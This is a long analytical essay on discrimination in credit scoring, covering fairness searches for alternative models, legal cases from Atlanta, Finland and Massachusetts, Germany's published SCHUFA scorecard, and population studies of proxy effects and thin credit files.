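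As a compromise, some lenders train candidate models without group data, then use that data only to choose among them. One engineer's legal department accepted this approach. Another bank gives its model builders a tool that estimates disparity without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they may run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information by trial and error.

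A search must also cover more than one pair of groups. One engineer described a table of two sexes by seven racial or ethnic groups, and a change that helps one group in the table can hurt another. The searches behind the FICO and German results were easier because each compared only two groups.

### How much accuracy to give up

Scorecards P and Q were equally accurate, but a search often finds a model that is much fairer and slightly less accurate. Lenders disagree about whether such a model counts as an alternative. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies tolerate no loss of performance, while other participants described searches that allow a loss of 1% or 2%. At many firms the fair lending team can only advise, and the business side decides. One bank's lawyer did not think lenders were expected to make unprofitable decisions.

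The objection to a zero tolerance is that it treats noise as a business need. Someone who works with lenders reported that modelling teams would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. On a test file with 1,000 defaults and 9,000 repaid loans, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of a little under 0.01. Comparing two models on the same loans removes much of that uncertainty, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of one millionth. Another participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a loss that is acceptable for the bank's safety should be unacceptable when the aim is to reduce disparity.

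That argument has a limit, because a lender that puts up with gradual decline to avoid the cost of retraining may still reasonably refuse to start from a lower level. A fixed percentage also means different things for different measures, and lenders variously use AUC, accuracy, the greatest separation between good and bad payers' scores, and forecast losses in dollars. In the German example, the alternative was more accurate, making 13 fewer mistakes on the 200 test loans, but it would have cost the lender money.

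The law doesn't set a number for acceptable added cost either. Hays and colleagues quote a 2020 housing department rule that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and a 2023 statement from the same department that some added cost does not rule an alternative out. They report that courts have not expected firms to bear large costs, but have not let them dismiss an alternative just because it adds some cost. Participants interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' examinations were the main reason they searched for alternatives at all. Those interviews ended before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders may now search less.

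Readable models may get the least attention. One bank's lawyer saw no real value in statistical tests of a linear or logistic regression on ordinary credit data, partly because the bank was not sure what it would change. But Gillis and colleagues improved a FICO model, a logistic regression on such data, by changing its weights.

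## Cases in which address, school or language entered a credit score

Disputes over credit scores have often been about one or two inputs that link an applicant to other people, such as a ZIP code, a college or a first language. An American court, a Finnish tribunal and a state attorney general have each handled such a dispute. In Germany, critics are now arguing over a scorecard whose points anyone can look up.

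### A ZIP code rating in Atlanta

In the 1970s Amoco, an American oil company, refused a petrol credit card to a woman named Cherry. Its letter gave three reasons: her level of income, the type of her bank references, and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area", which meant her ZIP code. Cherry was white but lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta. In April 1978 she sued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, arguing that because the city's housing was segregated, marking applicants down for their area amounted to racial discrimination. She also argued that the other two reasons were false, misleading or too vague.

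Amoco's system was a scorecard. A computer scored 38 facts about each applicant, including income, occupation and ZIP code, added up the scores and refused anyone below the pass mark. Amoco rated ZIP codes from 1 to 5, with low ratings for areas where its customers had a poor payment record. A rating of 3 left an applicant's chances unchanged, while a 2 or a 1, the rating for Cherry's area, reduced them.

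Amoco first argued that a white applicant could not complain of discrimination against Black people, a question no court had yet decided under the credit statute. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia explained in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1979) that the statute forbids discrimination against "any applicant" on the basis of race, without saying that the race must be the applicant's own. If Amoco's ratings did discriminate against Black neighbourhoods, white residents of those neighbourhoods would also be refused cards. The court therefore let Cherry sue, as the federal government had urged in a brief.

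Judge Orinda Evans heard the case without a jury in April 1980. Nobody disputed that Cherry would have received the card if her area had been rated 3 or above and the rest of her form had stayed the same. Everyone therefore knew which row of the scorecard had made the difference for her, but her claim required proof that the ZIP ratings generally disadvantaged Black applicants more than others.

The judge accepted that Cherry could try to prove this from effects alone, without showing that Amoco meant to discriminate. Otherwise, she reasoned, the statute would reach only the rare lender who openly gave race as a reason. (The CFPB's 2026 rule takes the opposite view.)

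Cherry's evidence in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980) came from a sociologist. Her lawyers gave him a list of the Atlanta ZIP codes that Amoco had rated 1 or 2, with the share of applications it had accepted in each. He used the 1970 census to estimate the non-white share of each area's population and plotted it against the acceptance rate. Acceptance rates fell as the non-white share rose, but the judge ruled for Amoco in June.

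### Why the plot failed

The sociologist's plot reflected the combined effect of all 38 inputs, but Cherry was challenging only the ZIP code rating. Suppose Amoco had rated every ZIP code 3, so that address affected nobody's score. If applicants in mostly Black areas had lower incomes on average, the computer would still have refused a higher share of them, and the plot would have sloped the same way.

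The plot also used the racial makeup of each area's residents, not of Amoco's applicants. Suppose an area is 80% Black, but only 50 of its 100 applicants are, and Amoco refuses 60 of the 100. Between 10 and 50 of those refused could be Black, so the refusal rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Cherry's own refusal, for example, counted on the plot as one from a mostly Black area, regardless of her race.

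Little better data existed, because Amoco had no record of its card applicants' race, which the rules barred it from asking about. The judge acknowledged this difficulty and looked for another way to reach the same conclusion. She wrote that the rating might be a mere substitute for race if nearly all white people lived in areas with neutral or high ratings and nearly all Black people lived in areas with low ones. She found no such pattern. Most of the low-rated areas were mostly white, and the combined population of all the low-rated areas was 60% white and 40% Black.

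Those figures support Amoco less than they seem to. They give the racial mix of the low-rated areas, but a disparate impact depends on how likely people of each race are to live in one. The judge also found that close to 70% of the region's Black population lived in the mostly non-white areas, all of which had low ratings. Suppose a quarter of the region's residents were Black and the rest white. Of every 1,000 people, 250 would be Black, and at least 175 of them would live in a low-rated area. If the number were 175, the 60 to 40 split would mean that about 260 of the 750 white residents also lived in such areas, which is 35%, half the rate for Black residents.

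This comparison isolates the ZIP rating, but it still covers residents rather than applicants. To get closer to applicants, the judge suggested taking people with incomes typical of Amoco's applicants and comparing what share of each race lived in low-rated areas. If the ratings penalized a high share of the Black group and a low share of the white group, Amoco would have had to show that the ratings improved its predictions. But nobody had given her the data, and she noted that Amoco had also rated some well-off white areas, such as Buckhead, at 2.

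Amoco won by arguing that the population figures in the sociologist's plot were wrong, and that the sociologist had only assumed that address caused the refusals and that applicants resembled their neighbours. It therefore never had to show that its ZIP code ratings predicted anything.

Amoco could have measured the rating's effect exactly by scoring every application twice, once with the real rating and once with a 3, and counting the results that changed. It still would not have known the applicants' race.

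### Sex and language in Finland

Nearly forty years later, a Finnish applicant won his case without having to show a pattern of refusals. The man, a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit in July 2015, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked why, the company first replied that it owed him no explanation, and then that a statistical scoring service had rated him.

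The man had no record of missed payments, so his score depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. An outside scoring service used population data to find how common bad credit records were in each group and set the points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea did not ask about his income.

This points system was readable, but apparently cruder than a scorecard fitted by regression. The description suggests that the supplier took each group's rate separately. If so, the points didn't account for overlap between groups, and a rural Finnish speaker could lose points twice for the same difference in risk.

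The man would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. On 21 March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of 100,000 euros if Svea continued it. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination. Direct discrimination is roughly what American law calls disparate treatment. Cherry had to prove that a ZIP code stood in for race, but the tribunal did not need a comparison of approval rates because the Finnish system scored protected attributes directly.

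Even so, reading the inputs did not settle everything. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, go through the tribunal's reasoning on each one:

- **Sex** was unacceptable because European Union law bars financial firms from using it as a risk factor.
- **First language** divided applicants along ethnic lines in practice, and the tribunal saw no compelling reason to allow it.
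- **Age** was unacceptable here, but might be legitimate for assessing young people with little credit history.
- **Place of residence** failed because the lender had no evidence that general data about an area revealed anything about one resident's ability to repay.

The Finnish tribunal needed to know only that sex was an input to the model, but for residence it wanted data. The Atlanta court also lacked data, but it held the gap against the applicant, while the Finnish tribunal held it against the lender. Who has to supply the missing data can matter as much to the outcome as what the model contains.

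The supplier gave men fewer points because more of them had bad credit records. The legal ban on using sex in credit scoring does not change those records. It only forbids lenders to use the difference, however well it predicts repayment. Sargeant and Magnusson instead take the ban to mean that sex has no place in a true model of repayment.

The tribunal also said that assessing creditworthiness means looking at a person's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely from statistics about other people. In one sense every scorecard relies on such statistics, because its points come from how past borrowers repaid. The tribunal's distinction makes more sense if it concerns which facts about the applicant earn points. A late payment is something the applicant did, whereas a first language only places the applicant in a group. According to AlgorithmWatch, a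 lender with no data on someone's own credit history may still calculate a score but may not refuse the loan on that score alone.

Svea's country manager replied that the company believed in equality but needed to be free to make its own overall assessment, and that no outside body should define its credit criteria. Svea also pointed out that the ruling affected every lender using statistical scoring. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who had brought the case, agreed on this point. Equinet quotes the ombudsman as saying that other lenders appeared to use similar scoring and that Svea had defended its own on economic grounds. Svea announced an appeal but never filed one.

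A year later a different Finnish regulator, the data protection ombudsman, ordered Svea to change its practices again, over an upper age limit for applicants. Applicants could not see the simple points used to score them, and the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the company's notices did not explain the logic of its automated decisions well enough for applicants to understand them.

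Other lenders have been slow to act on the ruling. Finland's financial supervisor reported in *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) that some firms offering unsecured consumer credit had not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law.

### Colleges in American lending

Upstart's lending model is a machine-learning system, not a scorecard. Outsiders cannot work through it by hand, but they could still test it. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared two similar hypothetical applicants for a five-year loan of 30,000 dollars. One had graduated from New York University and the other from Howard, a historically Black university in Washington. The Howard graduate would have paid almost 3,500 dollars more, according to *Examples of Consumers Harmed by Credit Discrimination*, a document from the National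 Consumer Law Center, another advocacy group. If the whole difference were interest, it would match the gap between, for example, a 10% rate and a rate of almost 14%.

In Atlanta and Finland, people also identified the input that mattered by changing one answer and keeping the rest the same. This method works on any model that returns a result for an invented applicant. A readable formula makes it faster and lets a reader check every value of an input instead of a few examples.

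But comparing one pair of colleges gives only weak evidence about race. The price difference might reflect something else about the two schools, such as how much their graduates earn, and it provides no information about Black graduates of New York University. Someone had to examine Upstart's results across its applicants to find out how Black applicants fared.

An independent civil rights monitor examined Upstart's model, and the company and its critics jointly announced the final report in March 2024. According to NCLC, the model did not use race or proxies for race, yet it approved Black applicants at lower rates. Upstart made some changes to reduce the difference but did not adopt all of the monitor's recommendations. NCLC wrote its summary to oppose the CFPB's plan to drop disparate impact, so it had reason to stress the harm. Its statement that the model used no proxies is more credible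 because it favours Upstart.

Both findings can be true, because Black and white applicants can differ in income, savings or debts even if no input counts as a proxy. Knowing that a model contains no proxies is therefore not enough to determine its approval rates, and the same would be true of a scorecard.

In the Massachusetts case, the student loan company Earnest settled with the state's attorney general for $2.5 million in July 2025. Its system was also more complex than a simple scorecard, combining what NCLC calls an AI model with a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The model used the cohort default rate, which is the average rate of default on loans associated with a particular college.

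A knockout rule is so readable that anyone who saw it could tell whom it excluded without using statistics. The college variable was harder to judge. It looked like a reasonable measure of risk and did not refer to race or national origin. Nobody could tell how it affected different groups without knowing which colleges their members had attended.

According to NCLC, the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants, and led to disparities in approvals and loan terms for one of Earnest's products. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the variable predicted default well enough to justify that effect.

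Earnest's variable works much like Amoco's ZIP rating, but it uses defaults among people from the applicant's college instead of her neighbours' debts. A careful borrower of any race gets a lower score if many people from her college defaulted, just as Cherry did because of her neighbours.

### Twelve published criteria in Germany

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. It introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, according to Miller's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a guide for foreigners. The new score uses twelve criteria, down from about 100, and each earns a published number of points, so people can see the points without suing. The total runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls the score the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and businesses now see the same number.

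SCHUFA's new score is a scorecard in the full sense, and three of its criteria measure how long a person has had an address, a credit card or a bank contract. *Age of the current address* gives no points for the first seven months, 63 after ten years and 94 after twenty. *Age of the oldest credit card* gives up to 81 points. *Age of the oldest bank contract* gives up to 69 and counts only contracts that carry a credit risk, such as a current account with an overdraft. The four people below are invented, but the point values are SCHUFA's.

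| Criterion | Aged 22, moved 8 months ago | Aged 45, moved 8 months ago | Aged 45, came to Germany 8 months ago | Aged 45, same flat for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current address | 6 | 6 | 6 | 94 |
| Oldest credit card | 24 (no card) | 81 (15 years) | 24 (no card) | 81 (15 years) |
| Oldest bank contract | 23 (4 years) | 69 (20 years) | 3 (8 months) | 69 (20 years) |
| Total for these three | 53 | 156 | 33 | 244 |

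According to Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance guide, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. The published rows are consistent with that, but they give points for time that young people and recent arrivals have not had. Someone who gets her first overdraft at 18 cannot earn all 69 points for bank contracts before she is 38, however reliably she pays. The newcomer in the table scores 123 points lower than someone of the same age who has lived at their current address for just as long.

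Some newcomers have no score because SCHUFA does not calculate one for people it has no record of. If a business asks about them, SCHUFA replies that it has no data. Newcomers cannot rely on credit history from their home country, according to IamExpat, a website for foreigners in Germany.

The points also change in some odd ways. A person with no credit card earns 24 points because, according to SCHUFA, there is no credit risk. A person with no bank contract earns 18. A credit card also counts as a bank contract, so someone who has neither and takes out a first card immediately loses 42 points. After a full year, she is still one point below where she started on the credit card row alone. Anyone can find this by reading the points, without access to SCHUFA's data, and a consumer could plan around it.

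Complaints followed within weeks. For *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected cases from its advice centres between March and May. One 22-year-old said the score treated ordinary facts of life at his age as risks. Others objected to losing points for moving house or for switching to a cheaper bank or phone contract. Some people felt they had to avoid switching providers to protect their scores. A man with more than 300,000 euros in available cash and no debts complained about a score of 695.

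Published points let anyone look up how much an error affects a score, but in one case they did not help the consumer correct the error or trace its source. A man found that SCHUFA was wrong about how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA offered to correct the record only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and he never learned where the wrong date had come from.

The federation says that these cases cannot show how common such problems are, and it reports nothing specifically about migrants. osna.fm's *Germany's Left Party Calls for Schufa's Abolition* quotes a politician named Ehling as saying that the score discriminates against certain groups and that the weighting of its factors remains opaque. The complaint about opacity is hard to reconcile with the published points, though they don't show how much each criterion contributes to differences across the population.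 A consumer advice centre was more cautious, telling the newspaper that published *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* that young people's complaints of unfair treatment were only partly justified.

SCHUFA defends these criteria on statistical grounds. It says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and that an old credit card shows its owner has handled credit responsibly for years. Even if both claims are true, some of the extra risk among movers may come from their age, which the score leaves out. Checking this would require comparing movers and non-movers of the same age, and doing the same for migrants. SCHUFA's explanation of the address criterion lists the points for each band but no default rates.

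The federation says its cases give no sign of the higher risk that the low scores imply. Complaints can't show whether that risk exists, because they don't show how a large group of similar people went on to repay. The points alone also don't show who gets a loan, because banks use other data as well. Losing 88 points after moving out of a flat where they had lived for twenty years might lead a bank to refuse one customer a loan but make no difference to another.

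Consumers may not know which score a business is using. In September, reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA still runs other models alongside the published one, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). Businesses can also request more credit data. SCHUFA rejected the charge that it is less transparent than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026).

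German law is starting to require more explanation of credit scores. On 21 October the Federal Court of Justice ruled that consumers should receive information about the old score when it puts a contract at risk, according to taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026). *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences a person's score most. A customer could already work that out from the points in the published score, but the disclosure could be her first sign of what counted against her in a mortgage score she has never seen.

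## What population studies of credit scores have found

SCHUFA's points are public, but outsiders cannot check how well young people or recent arrivals with low scores later repaid. American researchers have had such repayment data at least once. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Reserve to study how credit scores affect protected groups, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to do the same for the scores that insurers calculate from credit files.

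These studies and later ones address whether average scores differ between groups and whether the inputs act as proxies for group membership. Average scores clearly differ by race. Whether the inputs are proxies is harder to establish, because a large gap can arise even if no input is a proxy.

### A scorecard rebuilt by the Federal Reserve

Credit bureaus do not record race, so the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) combined credit records with Social Security data. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, supplied the records of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 2003 and again as of December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied each person's sex, date of birth and, if they had volunteered it, race. Most of the analysis covers the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores.

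The companies behind those scores keep their formulas secret, so the staff built their own model by turning industry practice into mechanical rules. Software divided each of 312 candidate inputs into bands, then added the inputs that best separated good payers from bad ones. A bad payer was someone who fell at least 90 days behind on an account during the following 18 months. The staff ended up with three scorecards: one for people with no more than two accounts, one for people with more accounts and a serious blemish such as a debt in collection, and one for everyone else.

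Avery, Brevoort and Canner used the same method in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2010) and printed every band and weight, so anyone can work through the model by hand. The scores in the table are percentile ranks, so about a quarter of all people score below 25. Recent immigrants here are people aged 30 or over who had applied for a Social Security card in the previous ten years.

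| Group | Average, rebuilt model | Average, TransRisk | Average, VantageScore | In the lowest quarter, rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 20% |
| Black | 25.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 61% |
| Hispanic | 37.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 38% |
| Asian | 54.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 15% |
| Under 30 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 31.2 | 41% |
| 62 and over | 67.7 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 9% |
| Recent immigrants | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 20% |

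The rebuilt model closely matches the two commercial scores, which makes it a reasonable substitute for them. The racial gap also appears across the range of scores, not only in the averages. On all three scores, the Federal Reserve found that a larger share of Black and Hispanic people than of white and Asian people fell below each score level, so a lender would refuse a larger share of them wherever it set its cut-off.

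In the 2007 version of the model, Black people scored an average of 28.3 points lower than white people. Differences within the three scorecards accounted for 11.0 of those points, including 7.7 from payment history. The other 17.3 came from which scorecard people were assigned to. In Avery and colleagues' data, 63% of Black people were on the scorecard for serious blemishes, compared with 29% of white people. The rule that assigns people to scorecards is simple and public, but it is not a row in any of the three tables, so a reader who compared only the rows would miss the largest source of the gap.

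The staff also ran a drop-one analysis. Removing an input usually moved a group's average score by a point or less, because the remaining inputs were correlated with it, so almost every input would have looked harmless by this test.

### Re-estimating the points without race

To test for proxies, the staff kept the inputs and bands but re-estimated the weights in ways that kept race from influencing them. If an input predicts default only because it indicates race, its weight should fall to about zero among people of a single race, and if it is only partly a proxy, its weight should still change.

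They did this both by fitting the model to white people only and by fitting it to everyone with race included, then leaving race out when calculating scores, much as Pope and Sydnor later proposed. Fitting to one group removes race completely but shows only how the inputs work for that group. Including race uses everyone's records but assumes race shifts all members of a group by the same amount.

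Both methods gave almost the same scores as the original model. The average for Black people rose by 0.1 points, and only about 2% of all people moved by 5 points or more. In Avery and colleagues' version, the white average rose by slightly more than the Black average, so the gap did not narrow. Critics suspected that the input for finance company loans penalized Black borrowers, so the Federal Reserve looked closely at it and found that its weights hardly changed either.

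Comparing ranks can miss a proxy effect. In the earlier example of recent movers, leaving out the group raised the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.15, but movers rank below non-movers either way, so nobody's percentile would change. The staff therefore compared the weights as well as the scores, and found only minor differences.

They attributed this to the inputs' low correlation with race, which was below 0.1 for every input in the model. That cannot be the full explanation, because the averages in the table imply a correlation of about 0.33 between the finished score and being Black rather than white. The inputs were more closely related to race together than separately, like the joint proxies described earlier.

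A better explanation may be that credit history predicts default so well that any proxy effect is small by comparison. Suppose each extra point of score lowers the default rate by 0.9 percentage points, and Black borrowers' default rate is 5 percentage points higher than that of white borrowers with the same score. A correlation of 0.33 means the Black share of borrowers falls by about 0.4 percentage points with each point of score. The proxy effect, *gd* in the earlier formula, is then 5% of 0.4, or 0.02 percentage points, about 2% of the score's total effect.

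Avery and colleagues also let the software choose the inputs again in each race-neutral setting, and it picked somewhat different ones. On one scorecard, for example, it replaced the share of credit limits in use on revolving accounts with the same measure for all accounts. The scores barely changed, but a reader comparing the two tables would have seen different reasons for them.

They found little or no evidence of disparate impact by race, but they used that term only for inputs that act as proxies for race. Under the legal definition, a 28-point gap could amount to disparate impact even if the model contained no proxies.

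The finding is also limited to a model built for research, which used three scorecards; a commercial developer would probably use more. Race was missing for about 16% of the people with scores, and many others had too little credit history to receive a score. The records end in 2004, before the financial crisis. Even so, of the studies covered here, only the Federal Reserve's work tested whether the weights in a repayment model change when race is taken into account, so it should count most on the question of proxies.

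### Age and the length of credit history

The same test had a different result for age. When the staff included age in the estimation, the average score of people under 30 fell by 0.4 points and that of people aged 62 or over rose by 1.5. They traced much of the change to one input, the average age of a person's accounts.

As with SCHUFA's points for old accounts, a reader would correctly conclude that this row hurts young people. When the staff dropped the input from the scorecard for people without serious blemishes, the average score for under-30s on that scorecard rose by 5.4 points. Removing only the row's proxy effect for age would instead hurt young people, although a reader might suspect that the row got its weight by standing in for age and expect the removal to help them.

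Avery and colleagues compared two bands of average account age, 16 to 33 months (the most common among people under 30) and 110 to 152 months (the most common among people aged 62 or over). On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the original model put these bands about 21 points apart. The difference was about 28 points when the model accounted for people's age. Account age predicted repayment better among people of the same age than across ages, so leaving age out had weakened the effect of account age on the score. In the formula *b* + *gd*, this means *b* and *gd* had opposite signs.

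Young people therefore lost points for their short credit histories, but fewer than they would have lost in an age-neutral model. The Federal Reserve warned that dropping length of credit history from the model would be counterproductive, since it already had too little weight. Giving it the age-neutral weights would remove nearly all of the proxy effect for young people and about half for people aged 62 or over, with a small loss of predictive power. However, developers of credit scores generally lack the data to estimate those weights. Avery and colleagues thought the effect was small enough to leave uncorrected.

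Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted. Their American credit files left out any credit they had used before they arrived, so the files looked like those of young people, although the immigrants repaid like others of their own age. The proxy effect for age slightly raised their scores, as it did for the young, so it does not explain why the scores were too low.

Dropping account age from the same scorecard would have raised recent immigrants' average score by 6.7 points, but it would also have moved 46% of people's scores at least one point in the wrong direction and only 30% in the right one. The Federal Reserve suggested collecting more information instead, such as rent payments and credit records from immigrants' home countries.

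### Insurance scores, and people inferred from places

The FTC's study, also published in 2007, covered car insurance, where scores predict claims instead of missed payments. It found that Black and Hispanic people tended to have lower scores than white and Asian people, and so probably paid relatively more for insurance, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*. One of the five commissioners dissented. Lower scores lead to higher prices whether or not any input is a proxy for race or ethnicity.

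Missouri's insurance department had reported a larger gap three years earlier. Kabler (2004), in *Insurance-Based Credit Scores*, collected average scores by ZIP code from 12 car and home insurers and compared them with census data. The average score was at the 18.4th percentile in areas where all residents were Black or Hispanic, and at the 57.3rd in areas where none were. This gap averaged 38.9 percentile points across the insurers and ranged from 17.8 to 57.4.

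Both averages are points on a fitted line. No ZIP code in Missouri was entirely minority, though several were more than 95% minority. After Kabler controlled for income, education, marital status, unemployment and other features of each area, the minority share was still strongly related to scores, and it was the most reliable predictor of all. He suggested that limited access to credit might be one reason. He had no data on claims, so he could not test whether the scores predicted losses or whether any input was a proxy.

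A gap between places is also different from a gap between people. Suppose two ZIP codes have 100 policyholders each. In one, 20 belong to a minority and 30 have poor scores. In the other, 80 belong to a minority and 60 have poor scores. How often minority policyholders have poor scores depends on what the analyst assumes:

| Assumption | Minority policyholders with poor scores | Others with poor scores |
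|---|---|---|
| Each group has the same rate in both places | 70% | 20% |
| Neighbours have the same rate whatever their group | 54% | 36% |
| None | 40% to 80% | 50% to 10% |

Without any assumption, it is even possible that minority policyholders have poor scores less often than others. The sociologist's plot in Atlanta failed for the same reason. Kabler used three methods, including one based on each of the assumptions in the table. The method he found most credible gave an average gap of 28.9 percentage points between minority and other individuals, with a range of 14.5 to 47.9 across insurers. All three methods showed a gap in the same direction, though its size varied, and he described these estimates as more speculative than the results for areas. The Federal Reserve's individual records make the direction more believable, though they concern lending scores.

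### Half a million scores in North Carolina

A more recent study had each person's score but not their race. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, examined the VantageScores, which run from 300 to 850, of about 500,000 people in North Carolina in March 2010. Most of the researchers work for a consultancy, and they present the study as an illustration of how to test a secret formula when nobody has recorded race. Scores averaged 648 among the tenth of people whose ZIP codes had the smallest share of white mortgage applicants, and 708 among the tenth whose ZIP codes had the largest share.

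Sandy and colleagues approximated the scoring formula with a linear regression on 13 facts from people's credit files, which explained 75% of the variation in scores. They then added the racial makeup of each person's ZIP code to the regression. Among people with the same 13 facts, those in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black scored 9.2 points lower than those in one that was 3.5% Black. Among people with mortgages, the difference was less than 5 points.

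The researchers treat the 9.2 points associated with a ZIP code's racial makeup as some evidence that Black consumers receive disproportionately low scores. But VantageScore calculates its scores from the credit file. If the researchers had known the exact formula and every input, racial makeup would have added nothing to their prediction, even if the gap between groups was large and the formula contained many proxies. The 9.2 points therefore come from whatever their approximation missed, such as an unmeasured input or a nonlinear relationship, and are weak evidence about how VantageScore treats Black consumers.

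The second test has a similar weakness. Sandy and colleagues followed the Federal Reserve's approach and refitted the regression using only ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white. They used it to predict scores for people in the ZIP codes with the highest Black shares. The average prediction was 658.7, against 658.9 from the original regression, and they concluded that the inputs were unlikely to be proxies for race.

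However, the study's regression predicted the score, while the Federal Reserve's predicted repayment. VantageScore applies one formula to everyone, so a regression fitted in mostly white areas should recover roughly the same weights even if those weights partly reflect proxies for race. The study is good evidence that scores differ between areas and that most of the difference comes from the contents of people's credit files. It cannot show whether some of the weight on those inputs comes from their correlation with race.

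### When the file holds too little

A score can also be less informative for one group than for another. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured how well VantageScore 3.0 distinguished mortgage applicants who later defaulted from those who didn't. Its AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants. If the AUC for other applicants were 0.80, it would be about 0.73 or 0.74 for these groups.

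They also had data on people whose mortgage applications had failed. These people had no mortgage to repay, so they looked at repayment of other debts, such as car loans. This is a reasonable substitute because, among people who did get mortgages, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage. The Federal Reserve had found only small differences between groups in how well its scores predicted default, but it studied everyone with a score, not just mortgage applicants.

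Blattner and Nelson trace the problem to thin files, which contain few accounts or little history. A thin file gives a scorecard less information, and the effect on approvals can be large even when the groups are equally likely to repay. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. In group A, 100 applicants have no credit record, compared with 500 in group B. Among people with a record, 77% have a clean one. Applicants in the same row of the table repay at the same rate in both groups.

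| Credit record | Would repay | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 693 | 385 |
| Blemished | 35% | 207 | 115 |
| None | 80% | 100 | 500 |

If the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it approves only people with clean records, who make up 69% of group A and 39% of group B. The adverse impact ratio is 0.56. The lender refuses 55% of the good payers in group B and 19% of those in group A.

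No row is wrong, and the scorecard is calibrated for both groups. Re-estimating the weights within either group would not change them, so the Federal Reserve's test would find no proxy effect. But the row for people with no record has 80 good payers for every 20 bad ones, and the scorecard has no information to separate them. A reader can see how many points the row earns, but not how many good payers it includes or which group most of them belong to.

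Thin files do not always lead to more refusals. If the lender accepted an 80% chance of repayment, it would approve everyone without a record, and group B's approval rate would be 89% against 79% for group A. Noise pulls people's predictions towards the average, so they lose loans when the lender demands better than average and gain them when it does not. To fix this, the lender would need new facts about the people in the last row, such as whether they pay their rent on time, rather than new weights.

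### Different risk, or a proxy for race?

The Federal Reserve's results support a strong defence of credit scores. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often. Black borrowers also repaid less well, on average, than other borrowers with similar scores. If the scores had understated how well Black borrowers would repay, they should have done better than others with similar scores, as recent immigrants did. Removing the influence of race from the weights changed almost nothing. On this reading, scores differ between groups because measured repayment risk differs, perhaps due to differences in income, wealth or job security, and the scores reflect that risk accurately.

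The re-estimated weights support this reading much more strongly than the comparison at equal scores. In the example of recent movers, group B also defaulted more often than its scores predicted, even though a third of the coefficient was a proxy effect. The table, with all figures in percentage points, compares that loan file with another in which moving raises the default rate by 15 percentage points in both groups and the groups are otherwise equally risky. A lender without group data would fit the same model to both files.

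| Test | File with a proxy effect | File without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default, group B minus group A | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of moving on the prediction, within group A | 15 | 15 |
| Actual default at the same score, group B minus group A | 20 | 0 |
| Effect of moving on actual default, within group A | 10 | 15 |

Comparing average scores, as the Missouri study did, cannot distinguish the two files. Fitting a regression to the scores within one group, which is close to what Sandy and colleagues did, cannot distinguish them either. Comparing default rates at equal scores does, but it can mislead in other cases. If equal shares of both groups had moved, group B would still default 20 percentage points more often at the same score, even though the coefficient would contain no proxy effect. Only the last test, which requires data on repayment and group membership for the same people,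 directly measures whether the input's weight depends on the group.

Even that test takes the repayment record as given. Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that the United States has a dual credit market rooted in discrimination, in which subprime and fringe lenders serve communities of color, and that scores reflect the riskiness of those lenders' products as well as of the borrowers. The Federal Reserve's own data offer some support, since Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores.

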